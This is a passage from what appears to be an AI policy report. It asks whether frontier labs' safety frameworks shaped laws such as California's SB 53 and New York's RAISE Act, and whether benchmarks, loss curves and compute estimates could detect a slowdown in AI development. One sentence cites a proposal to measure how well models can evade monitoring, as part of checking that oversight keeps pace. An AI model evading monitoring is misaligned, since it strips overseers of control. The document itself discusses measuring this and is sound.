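The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes the companies' pledges of that year as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". On the optimistic reading, the pledges and the companies' frameworks did advance one. Legislators could require a framework because several already existed, and a developer that had published one could hardly argue that the requirement was impossible to meet. The governors of California and New York each accepted a bill only after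 it had moved closer to what companies did. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom then recommended SB 53 to other states as a blueprint. New York followed it within three months.

The same facts can also be read pessimistically. Campos predicted in 2023 that companies would get a weak version of their policies into law, and the American states did pass a weak version. The duty to stop, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and California's compulsory audits were all dropped before the final texts, and New York's fines were cut by 90 percent.

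People outside the regulated companies also shaped these laws. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, brought forward the proposal for SB 53. Independent drafters wrote the EU's code, which started from the same company documents but kept a condition on development. That made it stronger than the American versions, so company practice does not fix the terms of every law based on it.

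Politics explains the difference better. Newsom had vetoed a much stronger bill a year after the first framework appeared, following heavy opposition from the industry and from members of his own party. Without the frameworks, California would therefore probably have passed no law in 2025, rather than a strong one. New York is less clear. A stronger bill had already passed there, and the governor could use California's law as a reason to weaken it, so the precedent of a mild law probably did displace a stricter one.

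On balance, more evidence supports the first reading when it comes to disclosure. There is little evidence for either reading on limits to development outside Europe, because American lawmakers have not yet enacted any. The next opportunity to do more comes in January, when New York's regulator can start making rules under the RAISE Act. If it requires the outside audits that California dropped, the framework laws will have been a first step. Developers will have good reason to ask it to keep to California's terms, since a single standard is cheaper to follow.

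## Measures of the pace of frontier AI

No American or European law in force sets a speed for frontier development, so any slowing since 2023 would have to come mainly from companies' own choices. A large enough slowdown should be visible in published measurements of how fast models improve. But these measurements are imprecise, and the main public ones leave out most unreleased models.

### What the measurements include

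The broadest public series is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. It combines scores from many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so researchers can compare models that took different tests. Claude Mythos Preview does not appear in the data because Epoch AI mostly scores models the public can use. A high score does not guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the institute's standard for an employee.

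METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes skilled people. METR estimates this time for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and calculates the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, this "time horizon" has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95 percent interval from 104 to 158 days.

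METR normally publishes results only for public models, though in May 2026 it added an early version of Mythos Preview. It considers estimates of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable. When it enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). As of October, its list had no time horizons for several leading models, so the list is little help in judging the pace of frontier AI in the second half of 2026.

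Pretraining loss measures a model before post-training, and lower is better. It is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure OpenAI proposed as a basis for limits. In November OpenAI published a chart of the loss of 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the chart also shows an internal model.

Anthropic followed in December with its own loss curve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs up to the company's latest internal models. Each company uses its own data, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights.

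Loss does not reflect anything a model learns in post-training, including from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026). These scores come from Anthropic's version of the index, which is not directly comparable with the public one, but at the public index's current rate, a 22-point difference is more than a year and a half of progress.

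### No slowdown in the record so far

Epoch AI's index shows one long lull, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, when the best score rose only from 126.2 to 126.5. Two of the main precedents, the White House commitments and Anthropic's first scaling policy, date from that period. A simpler explanation for the lull than either precedent is that OpenAI had a long lead and its rivals needed a year to catch up. The lull began four months before the commitments, and in August 2023 Anthropic's best model was still about 5 points behind GPT-4.

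From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the best models without built-in reasoning improved by about 6 points a year. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, four months after companies signed the Seoul commitments. Since that release, the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress had sped up. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, checked how well each predicted the following six months, then added more data and repeated the test. On three of four measures, including METR's time horizon, a separate, faster line for reasoning models described the data best. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. The method can therefore detect a change in pace, at least when the change more than doubles the rate, as this one did on the index, and there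 is about a year and a half of data on it.

Withholding Mythos Preview had a much smaller effect. The best public score was 158.6 on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would restrict the model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 on 23 April. Claude Fable 5, a similar model that Anthropic released in June, scored 162.5. If Mythos Preview would have scored about the same, the restriction kept the best public score about 4 points lower for 16 days, and less than 1 point lower from then until June.

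After 9 June, the best score did not rise again until at least mid-August, when the frontier was about 2 points below Epoch AI's trend, within the normal scatter. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 by 23 October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The trend value for that date was about 167.

OpenAI's loss curve shows progress accelerating. Cotra and colleagues calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test data.

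The loss curve is also limited for this question because it plots models by release date. If OpenAI held back a finished model, the curve would look flatter even though training had not slowed. A pause in training may not appear until months later, when the affected model would have come out. Anthropic's postponed pre-training run cannot yet have affected any of these series.

Companies' internal measures can include unreleased models, but outsiders cannot recalculate them. In October, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen steadily and that it saw no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November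 the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the quality and faster release of the Gemini 4 models. Both accounts can be true if further gains had become harder to find, but neither suggests a slowdown.

METR's assessors had direct access to internal evidence at Anthropic. Globaia reports that their estimate of the company's trend was higher than the one in an Anthropic system card, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. Public data can therefore understate the current pace. The assessors also saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months.

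### Why training compute is a poor speedometer

Outsiders once had a simpler method, estimating the number of computing operations used to train a model. Epoch AI still collects such estimates, but its comparison of American and Chinese models includes none for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Even accurate figures for training compute would miss much of the progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. He also discloses that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates had typically been too high. According to a later clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes post-training.

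This also weakens legal thresholds based on training compute, as Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). Anthropic's largest models may well exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53, but a developer could now come close to the frontier without crossing it.

Computing power still affects the pace, partly because researchers need it to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Delaying a training run therefore slows progress less if the experiments continue. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a run that starts six weeks late needs about 19 percent less computing power to produce an equally good model. A developer that still uses the original amount gets a better model than planned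 and makes up some of the lost time.

### How large a delay would have to be

Suppose a measure of capability doubles every four months, close to the rate of METR's time horizon, and one developer falls behind by the full length of its delay. After a delay of d months, its capability is 2^(−d/4) times what it would have been. A six-week delay (about 1.4 months) therefore puts the developer about 21 percent below its own trend at any given date. The table compares this with the points lost on Epoch AI's index at a growth rate of 14 points a year.

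| Delay | Below trend, if capability doubles every four months | Below trend on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 8% | 0.5 points |
| 6 weeks | 21% | 1.6 points |
| 3 months | 41% | 3.5 points |
| 6 months | 65% | 7 points |

The uncertainty in METR's measurements is much larger than a 21 percent drop. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's range was 2.3 times its central estimate, which equals almost five months of growth if capability doubles every four months. Errors that affect all models alike matter less when comparing them, so METR could probably detect a delay somewhat shorter than five months, but not a six-week delay from a single model.

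Epoch AI's index is more precise. Its trend predicts that the next frontier model will score 168.8 in early December 2026, with a 90 percent range from 165.2 to 175.0. The lower end is 3.6 points below the trend, or about three months of progress, so a model that would otherwise have been exactly on trend would have to be more than three months late to fall below the range. One model in twenty should fall below it by chance, so a convincing case for a slowdown would need several low scores in a row.

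These figures are for a developer that sets the frontier by itself. The frontier is the best model from any developer, so when the leader delays, it falls no lower than the level of the next rival. If the leader in the illustration delays for six weeks but a rival is only two weeks behind, the frontier drops by 8 percent instead of 21.

The gaps between leading developers are small. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, a gap of about seven weeks of progress. If OpenAI had stopped at that point while Anthropic kept to the trend, the frontier would have been at most about 2 points lower, which is within the normal scatter. But in August 2023, OpenAI led Anthropic by about ten months of progress at the rate of the time, so a long delay by OpenAI alone could have been visible.

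By October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all close to the top of the index. A delay would show in it only if all three fell behind by at least three months. The size of any delay is also limited, because other developers would eventually catch up. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months, with gaps from 4 to 14 months. If every American developer stopped, the frontier could fall about 8 points below trend before a typical Chinese rival caught up.

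A lasting reduction in speed would take longer to notice than a sudden stop. If the leading companies halved their rate of progress to 7 points a year, the frontier would take at least six months to leave the expected range. A temporary delay may also disappear from the data afterwards. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains that a company under a limit can keep finding better algorithms without using them, then catch up quickly when the limit ends, perhaps almost to its original trend.

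The record so far is therefore strong evidence against a long slowdown shared by the leading companies. It does not rule out smaller effects, such as a few weeks' delay at one company. Development might also have accelerated even more without the precedents, since the trend is only a guess at what would have happened in that case.

### Changes of direction

A company can shift substantial resources to safeguards without visibly changing its pace. If a developer moved a tenth of the computing power for its next training run to safety work, sixfold annual gains in efficiency would make up the difference in about three weeks. Such a shift could be seen only in direct measures of spending, staff or safeguards, and few of these exist.

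The measurements Anthropic published in September begin to fill this gap because they cover its use of computing power. The company expects the numbers to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down. So far it has published only one snapshot, which provides a baseline for later figures but cannot show a change. The only source for Anthropic's transfer of more than 100people from model-building teams is its own announcement. No public series tracks such moves across companies, and a staff count would not show how much computing power those people had.

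Tests of finished models can show whether safeguards improve, but not what developers give up for them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tracks capabilities and safeguards in models released between 2022 and October 2025, so it doesn't cover the restricted releases and training delays of 2026. Kaplan wants companies to measure their models' overall capability, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Regular results would show whether oversight was keeping up with the models.

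Researchers can more easily measure which capabilities developers choose to improve, at least in popular subjects. On Lee's separate scores, GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics with 170, and Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering with 167 to Astra's 164. But a developer could remove dangerous biological knowledge from its training data without much effect on either score. The acceleration Epoch AI found was concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. This concentration is the clearest change of direction in the public data, and reinforcement learning probably caused it, rather than a deployment precedent.
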